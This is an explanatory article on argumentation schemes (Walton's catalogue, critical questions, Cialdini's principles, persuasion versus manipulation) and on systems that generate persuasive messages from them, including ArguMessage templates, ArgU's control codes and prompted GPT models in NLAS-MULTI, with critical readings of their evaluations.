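# Generating persuasive messages from argumentation schemes: methods, checks and risks

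## What is an argumentation scheme?

An argumentation scheme is a reusable pattern of everyday argument, such as "an expert says so, therefore it is probably true". People use these patterns all the time, mostly without knowing that they have names. Philosophers and communication scholars have collected several dozen of them. Computer scientists began using them around 2000, both to analyse arguments that people had already written and to write new ones. A program can combine a scheme with suitable content to produce a persuasive message, such as a reason to eat less salt or to be wary of email attachments.

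### Premises, conclusion and slots

Every scheme has one or more statements called premises and a statement they support, called the conclusion. It also has slots, which are variables (usually single letters) that mark where specific content goes. A scheme with empty slots contains no claim to agree or disagree with. Filling the slots produces an argument.

*Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) introduces the idea with two hikers, Helen and Bob, on a trail in Banff. Bob points to some tracks and concludes that a bear has passed. This is an argument from sign. One premise is that A is true in this situation. The other is the generalisation that B is usually true when A is, because A is a sign of B. The conclusion is B. Here A is "there are tracks like a bear's on the trail" and B is "a bear came this way".

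Most schemes are defeasible, meaning that their arguments support a conclusion unless an exception or new information defeats it. In a deductively valid argument, anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves. Helen, however, can accept both of Bob's premises, that the tracks are there and that such tracks usually come from bears, and still deny without contradiction that a bear passed, because pranksters could have planted the tracks. Most everyday arguments are defeasible because they rely on generalisations and because people have to decide things before all the evidence is in.

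Logic textbooks long classified many of these patterns, including the appeal to expert authority, as fallacies. Walton and colleagues think that was a mistake. Courts rely heavily on ballistics and DNA experts, and in ordinary life nobody can check everything personally. A particular appeal to an expert may be strong, weak or fallacious, and the pattern alone is not enough to judge which.

### The argument from expert opinion

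The scheme for argument from expert opinion has three slots: E for the expert, S for the subject and A for the statement at issue. In slightly simplified wording it runs:

- **Premise:** E is an expert in subject S, and A belongs to S.
- **Premise:** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion:** A is (plausibly) true.

Suppose E is Dr Marsh, a cardiologist, S is heart and circulatory disease, and A is "eating less salt lowers blood pressure". The result is an argument that could appear in a health leaflet: "Dr Marsh is a cardiologist, and she says that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. So eating less salt probably lowers blood pressure."

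The scheme comes with six standard questions, called critical questions, that show where an argument of this kind can fail. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, calls such questions "pre-packaged cross-examination".

| Critical question | In general | For Dr Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible an expert is E? | Is she a qualified cardiologist who keeps up with the research? |
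| Field | Does A fall within E's own field? | Blood pressure does. A claim about back pain would not. |
| Opinion | What did E actually say that implies A? | Did she mean everyone, or only patients whose pressure is already high? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Does a maker of salt substitutes pay her? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree with A? | Do most cardiologists give the same advice? |
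| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for A? | Can she point to trials, or only to an impression from her own clinic? |

Critical questions are part of a two-person procedure in which one person, the proponent, puts forward an argument. If the argument fits the scheme and the other person accepts its premises, they should provisionally accept its conclusion. They may then ask a critical question. If the proponent has no adequate answer, the argument defaults and no longer supports the conclusion. A good answer restores the argument's original weight. This works well in conversation, but someone who thinks of a question while reading a leaflet or text message may have nobody to answer it.

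Critical questions differ in how much work they require of the questioner. It seems fair to expect Dr Marsh's evidence as soon as someone asks for it, but most people would want evidence from anyone who accuses her of being in the pay of a salt-substitute company. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes*, a later paper with the same title as the book, describe this as a problem of burden of proof, because some critical questions defeat an argument if they go unanswered, while others have no force until the questioner backs them up. One solution, which Thomas Gordon and Walton built into a program called Carneades, turns the questions into extra premises of different kinds. The proponent must support ordinary premises even if nobody has challenged them, whereas anyone who alleges an exception must supply the evidence for it.

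### The catalogue

The idea of an argumentation scheme goes back to Aristotle, who listed "topics", general principles from which a speaker could draw arguments. Medieval logicians carried on the work. The modern form dates from a 1963 doctoral thesis by Arthur Hastings at Northwestern University, which set out common patterns with their premises and conclusions and paired each one with critical questions. Walton worked on the approach from the 1980s until his death in 2020 and published a list of about twenty-six defeasible schemes in 1996. Lumer (2022) calls Walton's 2008 book with Reed and Macagno the standard exposition. Walton, Reed and Macagno count sixty-five schemes in the book's compendium, nearly all of them gathered from earlier literature, though later writers tend to give the figure as "about sixty".

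Six of the common ones, besides expert opinion and sign:

- **Practical reasoning**, from a goal to an action: "You want to lower your blood pressure, and eating less salt is a way to do it, so you should eat less salt."
- **Positive consequences:** "If you walk to work you will sleep better, so you should walk to work."
- **Popular practice:** "Everyone here drives a big car, so we should buy one too."
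- **Commitment:** "You promised your daughter you would stop smoking, so don't buy that packet."
- **Cause to effect:** "Fever makes people breathe fast, and he has a fever, so he will be breathing fast."
- **Sunk costs**, also known as argument from waste: "I have put five years into this thesis, so it would be a pity to give up now."

Some of these look better than others. The thesis example is close to one of Walton's own, about a doctoral student deciding whether to leave for law school, and many readers will think the five years are irrelevant. A scheme's inclusion in the catalogue is a sign that people often argue this way, not that the arguments are good. Critics who judge arguments by whether they lead to justified belief hold that many of the schemes, as they stand, are fallacious.

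The schemes also overlap. Practical reasoning has five critical questions: whether the person has other goals that conflict with this one, whether other actions would also serve it, which of them is most efficient, whether the action is feasible, and what side effects it would have. Anyone who raises the last question and says that the side effects are bad is making an argument from negative consequences, which is itself a scheme. A slippery slope argument is a special case of that scheme, in which a chain of steps leads from the first action to a disaster. Macagno and colleagues report that assistants who label arguments in real texts sometimes find it hard to choose among these overlapping schemes. It will therefore not always be clear whether a text follows a given scheme.

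Real arguments seldom consist of one scheme. The message about Dr Marsh ends with a fact about salt, which a reader could accept and still go on eating crisps. To turn that fact into advice, the writer has to add practical reasoning: you want lower blood pressure, eating less salt brings it about, so you should eat less salt. The conclusion of the first argument becomes a premise of the second. Macagno and colleagues find a longer chain in a few sentences by William Hague, the British foreign secretary, about Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. Hague classified the intervention as a violation of sovereignty, then appealed to the world's commitment to sovereignty, and on that basis warned of consequences. The warning is the most visible part of the argument, and Hague left several of the steps unstated.

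### Schemes and Cialdini's principles

Argumentation schemes are easy to confuse with psychologists' list of ways to persuade. *The Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) names six tendencies that lead people to comply with requests: reciprocation (people repay favours), consistency (they stick to what they have publicly committed to), social validation (they do what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. Social validation is now usually called social proof. Cialdini's organisation, Influence at Work, lists the second principle as "commitment and consistency" and has added a seventh, unity, but most work on computer-written messages uses the original six.

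An experiment that Cialdini retells shows how the authority principle differs from an argumentation scheme. In 1955 three researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had a man cross the street against the light and counted the pedestrians who followed. When he changed from casual clothes into a suit and tie, the number rose by 350 percent. The man knew no more than anyone else about crossing the road, and he made no argument, since he gave no premises and drew no conclusion.

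An argumentation scheme specifies which statements an argument needs and how they fit together. A principle of persuasion names a psychological route to compliance, such as authority, but knowing the principle is not enough to determine what to write. A person can convey authority without any argument, for example by wearing a suit. The scheme for expert opinion requires the message to include an expert, a field and an assertion, but following the scheme does not guarantee that the message will persuade anyone. Designers of persuasive software have paired schemes with principles, for example expert opinion with authority and popular practice with social proof.

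A single sentence can persuade both by giving a reason and by triggering a psychological effect, and it may be impossible to tell which one worked. Cialdini describes a dissertation by his former student Amram Knishinsky, who owned a beef-importing company. Its salespeople telephoned one group of customers with a standard request to buy. They told a second group, truthfully, that bad weather would soon make Australian beef scarce, and purchases more than doubled. The increase may reflect the pull of scarcity, as Cialdini argues, but a coming shortage is also a good reason for a supermarket to stock up, so a buyer who reasoned from goal to action would have done the same. A third group also heard that the news came from exclusive sources, and increased its orders by more than 600 percent. Exclusivity is a much weaker reason to buy beef, so this further increase is better evidence of a psychological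 effect than the first.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation, as they define it, bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a harm to the person even when it fails to change anyone's mind, because the attempt already disregards the person's right to think the matter through.

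The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the distinction between persuasion and manipulation as contentious in practice, and philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family handles some cases well and others badly. For example, requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and peer pressure, because they are hard to miss, and requiring it to be a trick still excludes honest peer pressure.

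Of these ideas, trickery is probably the most useful for understanding messages that follow a scheme. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and a respectable pattern of argument disguises them very well. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments in tweets, similarly argues that fallacies get their persuasive force from fitting the same schemes as legitimate arguments.

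The salt message can serve either purpose. If Dr Marsh is a practising cardiologist who gave that advice on good evidence, the message is honest persuasion, and a reader who works through the six questions will find satisfactory answers. The message would have the same two sentences and the same scheme if Dr Marsh were an actor in a white coat. Cialdini draws this contrast with advertisements for a headache remedy. A campaign that relies on real scientific evidence benefits the buyer too, but one that dresses actors in lab coats does not. In the 1970s the actor Robert Young, famous for playing a television doctor, successfully promoted decaffeinated coffee on health grounds.

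The case is less obvious if Dr Marsh is real, competent and sincere, but claims that salt has no effect on blood pressure, and the writer knows that nearly all of her colleagues disagree. Both premises are true. The consistency question would defeat the argument, but a reader who has never heard of the disagreement has little reason to ask it. Philosophers differ on whether this is manipulation or just one-sided advocacy. On Mills's account it is manipulation, because the writer knows that the reason is a bad one. Arguments from popular practice vary in a similar way. "Most people on your street recycle" is information about what neighbours do. Adding "and they will notice if you don't" turns it into pressure, even though nothing is hidden and possibly nothing is false.

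### Why slots suit software

A scheme's slots separate the part of an argument that changes from the part that stays the same, which only has to be written once. Given a list of goals and the actions that serve them, a program can then generate an argument from practical reasoning for every matching pair. Schemes also resemble the if-then rules that computers have long handled well. In a formal version that Reed and Walton published in 2005, each premise and conclusion has a type, so software can reject the wrong kind of content before it builds an argument. The fourth version of Carneades constructs arguments in this way from about twenty schemes. A type check can keep a day of the week out of the slot for an expert, but it will accept an actor in a white coat unless someone has told the program who is really a doctor.

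## How do templates turn a scheme into a message?

A template system inserts content into fixed sentences. These sentences hold the structure of the argument, so systems differ mainly in where they get the content. Some look it up in a store of facts that experts prepared. ArguMessage, which Rosemary Thomas, Nir Oren and Judith Masthoff presented in 2018, gets it from a person who types answers to a few questions.

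### Earlier systems

The programs Daphne (2000) and Portia (2007) encouraged healthy eating well before ArguMessage. *Is ArguMessage effective?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) describes both as conversational agents based on argumentation. Grasso, Cawsey and Jones built Daphne around the conflicts that arise when one party advises another. Mazzotta, de Rosis and Carofiglio designed Portia to adapt its persuasion to the user.

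Nancy Green's GenIE Assistant drafts the letter that a genetic counsellor sends to a client after they have met. Green's article on the system, *Natural language generation of biomedical argumentation for lay audiences*, sets a different goal, transparency. Readers should be able to find an argument's premises and conclusion, so that they can judge it, challenge it or reconsider it when new findings come in. The designers studied 21 real letters and based their model mainly on nine of them, written by four authors at different institutions. They found that counsellors explain genetic disease with eight kinds of concept, such as genotype, symptom and test result, which they link mostly by cause and effect. GenIE's knowledge base stores the facts about a patient in the same form.

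To support a claim, GenIE looks for a scheme that fits the stored facts. Suppose a patient has hearing loss, and the knowledge base records that two mutated copies of the gene GJB2 can cause it. GenIE can then construct an argument from effect to cause, concluding that the patient has two mutated copies. It first checks whether the counsellor believes something else caused the hearing loss, and if so, it does not use the argument. This check serves as a critical question, applied before anyone reads the letter.

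A knowledge base of this kind is practical for a narrow field such as single-gene disorders. Building one that covered everything a health campaign might want to tell people would be much harder. ArguMessage avoids this problem by not using a knowledge base.

### Why its designers gave up writing messages by hand

ArguMessage grew out of research on tailoring healthy-eating messages to personality. The team needed messages that each expressed only one of Cialdini's six principles. They wrote the messages by hand, then asked more than 150 people to sort them by principle to see whether readers recognised the intended one.

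They measured agreement with a statistic called free-marginal kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the proportion of pairs of raters who put a message in the same category, and k is the number of categories. The threshold was a kappa of 0.4. With six categories, raters who sorted at random would agree one time in six, and a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to P = 0.5, so a message could pass when only half the pairs of raters agreed on its category. This fairly lenient standard suggests that the principles are hard to tell apart, even in messages that researchers wrote specially to separate them.

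The process was slow, and researchers would have had to repeat it for each new message. Other researchers had mostly skipped the sorting. Thomas and colleagues list five earlier studies of health messages, including one that weighed the vitamin D in sunshine against the risk of skin cancer. In all five, the researchers wrote the messages themselves and didn't check beforehand that the messages were of the intended type.

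Thomas and colleagues argue that schemes remove the need to validate messages one by one. If people confirm once that a pattern of argument expresses a principle, then every message built on that pattern ought to express it too. This seems right, at most, for the type of argument. Messages from one template share a structure, but some may be muddled or false.

### Fourteen schemes and four principles

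The team adapted fourteen schemes from Walton, Reed and Macagno's book and paired each with one of Cialdini's principles.

| Principle | Schemes in ArguMessage |
|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | Commitment with goal; practical reasoning with goal; waste with goal; sunk cost with action; values with goal |
| Authority | Expert opinion with goal; rules with goal; position to know with goal; memory with goal |
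| Liking | Practical reasoning with liking; practical reasoning with goal and liking; position to know with goal and liking |
| Social proof | Popular opinion with goal; popular practice with action |

Reciprocation and scarcity have no schemes. Both are awkward to apply to advice about food, because a message about vegetables doesn't do the reader a favour they could return, and vegetables are rarely scarce.

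The words "with goal" mark a change to the original schemes. The catalogue's argument from expert opinion ends with a statement that is plausibly true, and the writer needs a second argument to turn that into advice. ArguMessage combines the two arguments. One of its messages begins "A nutritionist recommends that you keep a log of your daily calorie intake", adds that the purpose is to manage that intake, and concludes that the reader should follow the recommendation. The message is short enough to send as a text, but it leaves out the claim that keeping a log works, which is the part an expert could be wrong about.

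ArguMessage also separates waste from sunk cost, although the catalogue treats them as two names for one scheme. Its waste messages warn that earlier effort will be wasted if the reader stops now. Its sunk-cost messages remind the reader of an earlier commitment, which makes them hard to distinguish from arguments from commitment.

Some of the pairings of schemes with principles are debatable. Practical reasoning comes under commitment and consistency, presumably because people who have a goal should act consistently with it, but almost any advice would qualify on that view. Schemes with the same principle also may not behave alike. *Can I Influence You?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) found in tests with readers that two authority schemes could get quite different ratings.

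### From answers to a finished message

A writer using ArguMessage first sees a scheme, labelled a "recipe", with a description and an example of the message it produces. A question for each slot appears below. When the writer is happy with the answers, the program inserts them into the template and displays the result.

The simplest templates have one slot. For the waste scheme, a writer might enter "check for genuine links in incoming emails", and the template supplies all the other words. The finished message opens "If you stop trying to check for genuine links in incoming emails now", warns that all previous efforts will be wasted, and urges the reader to continue.

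The scheme for commitment with goal has three slots. Two messages in *Can I Influence You?*, one about food and one about email, follow the same pattern and show what its fixed wording must be. Suppose a writer wants people to eat fruit for the sake of their skin texture:

| Slot | Fixed words before it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | As you want to | improve your skin texture |
| First action | you are committed to | eating fruit every day |
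| Second action | So, you are also committed to | keeping a bowl of fruit on your desk |

The template ends by repeating the first action as the reason for the second. The finished message is "As you want to improve your skin texture, you are committed to eating fruit every day. So, you are also committed to keeping a bowl of fruit on your desk as it helps you to eat fruit every day."

The first action appears twice and needs a different verb form each time, "eating" after "committed to" and "eat" after "helps you to". The published food message uses both forms correctly, but the email message has "you are committed to check whether website links are genuine", apparently because the same words went into both places.

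ArguMessage reduces such errors by giving writers half-written answers to complete. One begins "the goal of the user is to", which leads the writer to continue with a plain verb such as "improve" or "lose". The method only works if people finish the phrase as intended, because typing a whole sentence after it will produce a garbled message.

The fruit message is grammatical, but its reasoning is weak because the template infers a commitment from a wish. In the catalogue's argument from commitment, the person has actually committed to something, like the father who promised his daughter that he would stop smoking. Many people who would like better skin have never committed to eating fruit, so they could reasonably reject the message's first sentence. The writer cannot fix this by choosing better answers, because the inference is in the template's fixed words.

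### The 2019 evaluation

Thomas and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people with no training in argumentation could use the system and would be satisfied with the messages. Each participant was asked to write three messages from three randomly chosen schemes. After each message, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and could leave comments.

The first study, on healthy eating, had 72 participants in the United States, whom the team recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The second, on email security, had 40 participants with some knowledge or experience of guarding against phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal information. The team found them through mailing lists and personal contacts.

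| | Healthy eating | Email security |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes | 14 | 9 |
| Messages written | 216 | 106 |
| Approved as they stood | 61 | 46 |
| Acceptable after minor corrections | 42 | 12 |
| Rejected | 113 | 47 |
| Copies of the example, among those rejected | 63 | 27 |

(The published figures for email security leave one message unaccounted for.)

Just under half of the healthy-eating messages were usable, as were a little over half of those on email security. The biggest problem was that many participants submitted the example message, or a close copy, as their own. Others wrote about the wrong subject, such as physical exercise instead of food. Difficulty with the schemes themselves was less common. Participants followed the instructions for 84 percent of messages in the first study and 90 percent in the second. Leaving out the copies raises the first figure only to 86 percent.

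Before the second study, the team added a practice module and put the warning against copying in bold. The program also began to tidy answers automatically, for example by removing stray capitals and extra full stops. Copying fell only from 29 to 25 percent, even though the second group had been recruited for their knowledge, so haste among the paid workers in the first study may not explain the copying there. A health professional writing a real campaign would have more reason to produce something new, although neither study tested that.

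Satisfaction with the healthy-eating messages was mostly good. Expert opinion had the highest mean, 4.15. Eight schemes scored significantly above the midpoint of 3, and four did not differ significantly from it. Memory with goal (2.57) and values with goal (2.23) scored below it, and the team removed both.

They also dropped the three liking schemes before the email study, because liking was harder to apply to email security and readers in earlier studies had found liking messages the least persuasive. Writers had given these schemes satisfaction ratings between 3.89 and 4.07, so their satisfaction was evidently a poor guide to what readers would think.

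Scores for email security were lower, from 2.79 for sunk cost to 3.80 for position to know and for rules. Expert opinion fell to 3.00. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject, which is plausible, but the participants were also different, and people who know about phishing may give lower scores. Sunk cost's score of 4.00 in the first study was based on only six messages.

These ratings also need some caution because the averages include rejected messages, so nearly three in ten of the healthy-eating ratings were for copies of examples that the researchers had supplied. Everyone was also rating a message they had just produced. The results are reasonable evidence that the templates yield text that sounds natural enough to the person using them, but not that the text persuades anyone.

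The studies also did not compare ArguMessage with writing messages by hand. Thomas and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, and explain that no similar system existed to test ArguMessage against. The system was originally built to save time, but the evaluation did not measure whether it does.

### Three further checks

The designers planned to check the messages in three stages. Experts in argumentation would judge whether each message matched its scheme, dietitians would judge the advice, and readers would then rate how persuasive it was. This order makes sense because ratings of a message that does not follow its scheme would not show how well the scheme persuades, and there is little point in measuring how persuasive bad advice is.

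By the time of the 2019 evaluation, the study with argumentation experts was under way. The team also planned to interview subject-matter specialists and have them write messages for practical use. They had started with lay people partly because specialists are hard to recruit and would take a long time to make sure their advice was accurate. They reasoned that if lay people could manage the templates, specialists could too. That is probably true, but the team's concern about time also implies that the slowest part of a specialist's work is checking the facts, which a template doesn't shorten.

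### What templates guarantee

A template fixes the wording of every message except what fills the slots, so reviewers know the rest in advance and the program never adds a claim of its own. This is useful to researchers, who can change the scheme and keep the topic the same, and to a health service that has to approve each sentence it sends out.

A fault in a template recurs in every message generated from it. One practical-reasoning message says that cutting out "added sugars, white flours, white rice and soft drinks" helps with losing weight, and concludes that the reader ought to do it. Its template leaves out the scheme's premise that the reader wants to lose weight, so an underweight reader will get the same advice as anyone else.

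The slots are a separate source of error, because the program accepts whatever the writer types. ArguMessage produced a message in which a college football star recommends a high-protein diet for energy. It has the form of an argument from position to know, which relies on a source who is well placed to know the facts, but an athlete who knows a lot about training may not know much about nutrition. Another message includes the claim that the reader earlier committed to eating vegetables with every serving, which may not be true of every recipient. The reasons for rejecting messages in the 2019 evaluation did not include untrue claims.

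Text generated from a template can have correct content and still read badly. In *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2019) used fixed connecting words to join statements from a BBC radio debate about debt, deliberately leaving the speakers' words unchanged. One result was "Therefore In some ways you need that discipline, don't you". The connection between premise and conclusion is clear, but nobody would write the sentence. A human editor would rephrase the speaker's remark, but a simple template can only put words before and after it.

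Cerutti and colleagues also list what a system needs to generate language: a source of knowledge, a purpose, a model of the audience and a record of what it has already told them. ArguMessage has a purpose and gets its knowledge from the writer. It has no model of the reader and no record of earlier messages, so it cannot answer a critical question or detect repetition. Thomas and colleagues suggest extending it to dialogue. Someone who received a message every day would also soon recognise the template, and within such a system the only remedy is for a person to write more templates.

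## How do language models write to a chosen scheme?

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes in response to an instruction called a prompt. It can word the same scheme differently each time without anyone writing a template, but nothing guarantees that the result will follow the scheme's structure. ArguMessage's template for expert opinion always produces a message that names a source and reports a recommendation. A language model prompted to use the same scheme may leave out the expert or argue from consequences instead.

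A text has scheme fit if it has the structure of the scheme its writer set out to follow. Template designers can check this once for each template, but with a language model, someone has to check every text, or at least a good sample.

### Training with control codes

Saha and Srihari (2023) trained a model called ArgU to follow schemes, using tens of thousands of labelled arguments. ArgU uses BART, a small language model by today's standards. It takes a topic, one to four facts, a stance (pro or con) and a scheme, and writes a short argument. The "facts" are phrases such as "mandatory death sentence", and the system doesn't check whether they are true.

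The model receives the stance and the scheme as control codes, which are special words placed before the text. In training, the same code precedes every argument from authority, so the model learns to follow that code with an appeal to authority. Five scheme labels cover arguments from consequences, from a goal to the means, from a rule or principle, from a source's knowledge and from a source's authority, and a sixth covers everything else.

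The main version of ArgU works in two steps. It first writes an argument template, a sentence frame with gaps for the facts, and then turns this into the finished argument. Let F stand for the topic and facts, s for the stance, c for the scheme code, T for the template and A for the argument. The model then splits its task as follows:

P(T, A | F, s, c) = P(T | F, s, c) × P(A | T, F, s, c)

The first factor is the probability of a template given the facts and codes. The second is the probability of an argument given the facts, codes and template. Saha and Srihari also trained a one-step version, which learns P(A | F, s, c) and generates the argument without first generating a template.

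The reason for the split is that a frame like "A has shown evidence in B" works for any topic. It can connect the death penalty with crime, or gun laws with gun violence. People wrote ArguMessage's templates in advance, whereas ArgU writes a new one for each argument. Here are three that it produced from the same two facts, "human rights around the world" (0) and "mandatory death sentence" (1):

| Scheme and stance | Template | Argument |
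|---|---|---|
| Source authority, con | [0] advocates have long argued that [1] | "human rights advocates have long advocated that mandatory death sentences should be abolished" |
| Rule or principle, pro | [1] is not a violation of [0] | "mandatory death sentence is not a violation of human rights" |
| Rule or principle, con | [1] is a violation of [0] | "mandatory death sentence is a violation to international human rights law" |

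In the argument from authority, the template does not specify what the advocates argued. The model supplied the view that such sentences should be abolished, which appears in neither fact.

### The corpus behind ArgU

Training of this kind needs many arguments with scheme labels, and few existed. Saha and Srihari started with 2,990 arguments, already labelled by scheme, that crowd workers had written for an earlier project using a stock of 205 facts. Annotators marked the words that expressed a fact in about half of these arguments, and a program trained on their marks did the rest. A second program, trained to find both facts and schemes, then labelled a much larger collection of arguments, mostly from Reddit and other web pages. After filtering, the corpus had 69,428 arguments on six topics: abortion, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, gun control, the death penalty and school uniforms.

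About 96 percent of the scheme labels in this corpus therefore come from a program. To check them, Saha and Srihari first had a human evaluator label 30 arguments from the original set. The evaluator's choices matched the existing labels for only 53 percent of these arguments, and the researchers preferred the evaluator's choice in a few of the other cases. The evaluator then reviewed 200 of the program's labels and agreed with 73 percent.

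The second figure is probably higher because the task was easier. Schemes overlap, so a reader may accept a label they would not have picked. Still, if the evaluator was right, roughly a quarter of the program's labels were wrong, and ArgU was trained on most of them.

The labelling program also did worse on unfamiliar topics. Its overall score for naming schemes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.95 when the test arguments shared their topics with the training arguments, but between 0.69 and 0.82 when the topics were new. This suggests that the program had partly learned what people say about guns or abortion, as well as how they argue.

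### Did the codes work?

Two raters judged arguments that four versions of ArgU had written for the same 50 test cases. Two versions received codes for both the stance and the scheme, one received only the stance code, and one received only the scheme code.

| Version | Right stance | Right scheme | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both codes, one step | 78% | 83% | 4.01 |
| Both codes, two steps | 80% | 83% | 4.06 |
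| Stance code only | 84% | 79% | 3.98 |
| Scheme code only | 65% | 79% | 4.17 |

All four averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for fluency. The stance code helped, since the version without it took the wrong side about a third of the time.

The evidence for the scheme code is much weaker. The version that never received one still produced the right scheme in 79 percent of cases. The full versions did four points better, a difference of two arguments out of 50. One likely explanation is that the facts reveal the scheme. They came from an existing argument with that scheme, and a phrase like "human rights advocates" suggests an appeal to authority even without a code. A stricter test would give the model the same facts with each scheme code in turn and count how often the argument changed to match the code.

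Writing a template first did not improve scheme fit either, although it may have helped slightly with logic. The model also did not always follow its template. In one case it wrote a template in which a measure "has been proven to be effective", but then argued that the measure had "been proved to be ineffective". This reversal happened to produce the stance the code required.

In another case ArgU swapped pro and con. One of its facts was "stop people from having abortions". The argument that should have favoured abortion described banning it as "an important stepping toward reproductive rights", while the argument against abortion contained the claim that a ban "does nothing to advance" those rights. Saha and Srihari think that the model had learned to associate "con" with negation. That often works, but this fact was already negative, so negating it produced an argument for the other side.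 A campaign that used such a system without checking its output could publish fluent arguments against its own position.

### Putting the scheme in the prompt

In *NLAS-MULTI*, Ruiz-Dolz, Taverner and colleagues (2024) put the scheme in the prompt instead of training a model. They criticised ArgU's corpus because its arguments are short labelled sentences with no separate premises or conclusion. Their own arguments state each premise and the conclusion in full.

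Each prompt had three parts. The first named the scheme, the stance and the topic, as in "Provide a position to know argument in favour of euthanasia". The second gave the scheme's premises and conclusion with their slots. The third was an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, so that a program could separate the premises from the conclusion.

At first, the model often left the variables in a scheme unfilled. For example, Walton's scheme for position to know begins "Source s is in position to know", where s stands for somebody, and the model often returned it with the s still in place. Putting square brackets around the letter, as in "source [s]", helped a good deal because it marked the slot as something to fill, but the model still had trouble identifying what belonged in some of the slots.

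The researchers then replaced the letters with descriptive names where they could. "Source s" became "[Someone]" and the subject f became "[Domain]". With these names, the model would put a person or group in the first premise and repeat it in the second. A name like "[Someone]" works as an informal version of Reed and Walton's types, although it does not prevent the model from inserting unsuitable content.

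Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues chose 20 schemes, 50 topics (from climate change to whether UFOs exist) and two stances, which makes 2,000 combinations. They requested an argument for each combination in both English and Spanish. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the first set, and linguists who knew the theory marked each argument as valid or not. GPT-4 then replaced the invalid arguments, using the same prompts.

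| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments requested | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Valid after the first pass | 1,496 (74.8%) | 1,794 (89.7%) |
| Failures that GPT-4 put right | 397 of 504 | 123 of 206 |
| Valid after both passes | 1,893 (94.7%) | 1,917 (95.8%) |

The totals after both passes show how many requests eventually led to a valid argument when a person read every first attempt and sent the bad ones to GPT-4, so they are not the success rate of either model. Someone who used GPT-3.5-Turbo without checking its output would have got only the first-pass rate. GPT-4's results are also hard to compare with GPT-3.5-Turbo's because GPT-4 received only the cases that GPT-3.5-Turbo had got wrong.

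Both models are now several generations old. A current model would very probably do better with the same prompts, since GPT-4 already repaired nearly four fifths of the English failures. The lesson about naming slots may also matter less now, but it is easy to follow.

Some of the failures had little to do with the model. One of the 20 schemes, inconsistent commitment, concludes that a person's commitments conflict, and it's hard to see how such an argument could be for or against euthanasia. The researchers counted it as valid only if the first of the two commitments matched the requested stance, so they rejected many arguments whose logic was fine. Most of the Spanish rejections involved this scheme.

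### What "valid" meant

The linguists counted an argument as valid if it followed the scheme, kept to the topic and took the assigned side. They did not consider whether it was sound, strong or persuasive, and they accepted some arguments that readers might find unconvincing. An argument that cited Dr Marsh on salt would have been valid even if Dr Marsh did not exist.

One example that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues present as a success shows how much room this leaves. Its premises are that medical professionals are in a position to know about treatment options for terminally ill patients, and that many of them consider euthanasia a humane option for patients in unbearable suffering. It concludes that euthanasia can be "morally justifiable" for such patients.

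In the scheme, the conclusion repeats the statement that the source asserts. Here "humane" in the premise becomes "morally justifiable" in the conclusion. Many people would accept the first but dispute the second, and knowing about treatments does not make anyone an authority on morality. A strict reader could reject the argument just for not fitting the scheme, though a more lenient one would say the pattern is clear enough.

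The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the linguists agreed on 200 arguments in each language. It works like the version that ArguMessage's designers used, but estimates chance agreement (C) from how often each rater used each label instead of treating every category as equally likely. Kappa was 0.65 for English, which is substantial agreement, but only 0.22 for Spanish.

The difference between the languages is surprising, because there were 23 disagreements in English and 21 in Spanish. If two people judged each argument, they agreed on 88.5 percent of the English arguments and 89.5 percent of the Spanish ones. But the Spanish raters accepted nearly everything, so they would usually agree by chance. The published figures imply that the agreement expected by chance, C, was about 0.67 for English and 0.87 for Spanish. The other version of kappa would have been close to 0.8 for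 both languages.

The low figure also shows real disagreement between the Spanish raters, who agreed that most of the arguments were fine but hardly agreed at all on which were not. On the same assumption, it implies that they both rejected the same argument only about four times and disagreed about 21 others. In English, both raters would have rejected about 30. The higher first-pass rate in Spanish may therefore partly reflect more lenient raters, especially as only one person worked in both languages.

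### Can software check scheme fit?

The linguists who worked on NLAS-MULTI read 4,710 arguments, including second attempts. Anyone producing messages in large numbers would want a program to read them instead.

In *Argumentation Knowledge Generation for Effective Deliberation* (2023), Al-Khatib and Staudte wrote prompt templates by hand, each for a particular scheme, and combined them with several language models and a range of controversial topics. The method could produce, for example, several arguments from cause to effect about smoking. It produced too many arguments for people to read, so a program scored each one on richness of content, stance, relevance and whether it was an argument. People then evaluated only the arguments with the highest average scores.

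The quality ratings of these arguments dropped noticeably when people judged them. Some of this drop was to be expected, because when a program's scores contain errors, the highest-scoring arguments will include many that it overrated. None of the four measures tested scheme fit, so an argument from consequences could have scored well on all four even if the request was for an argument from expert opinion. Al-Khatib and Staudte also found that quality varied a good deal with the type and complexity of the scheme, which makes one overall score even less informative.

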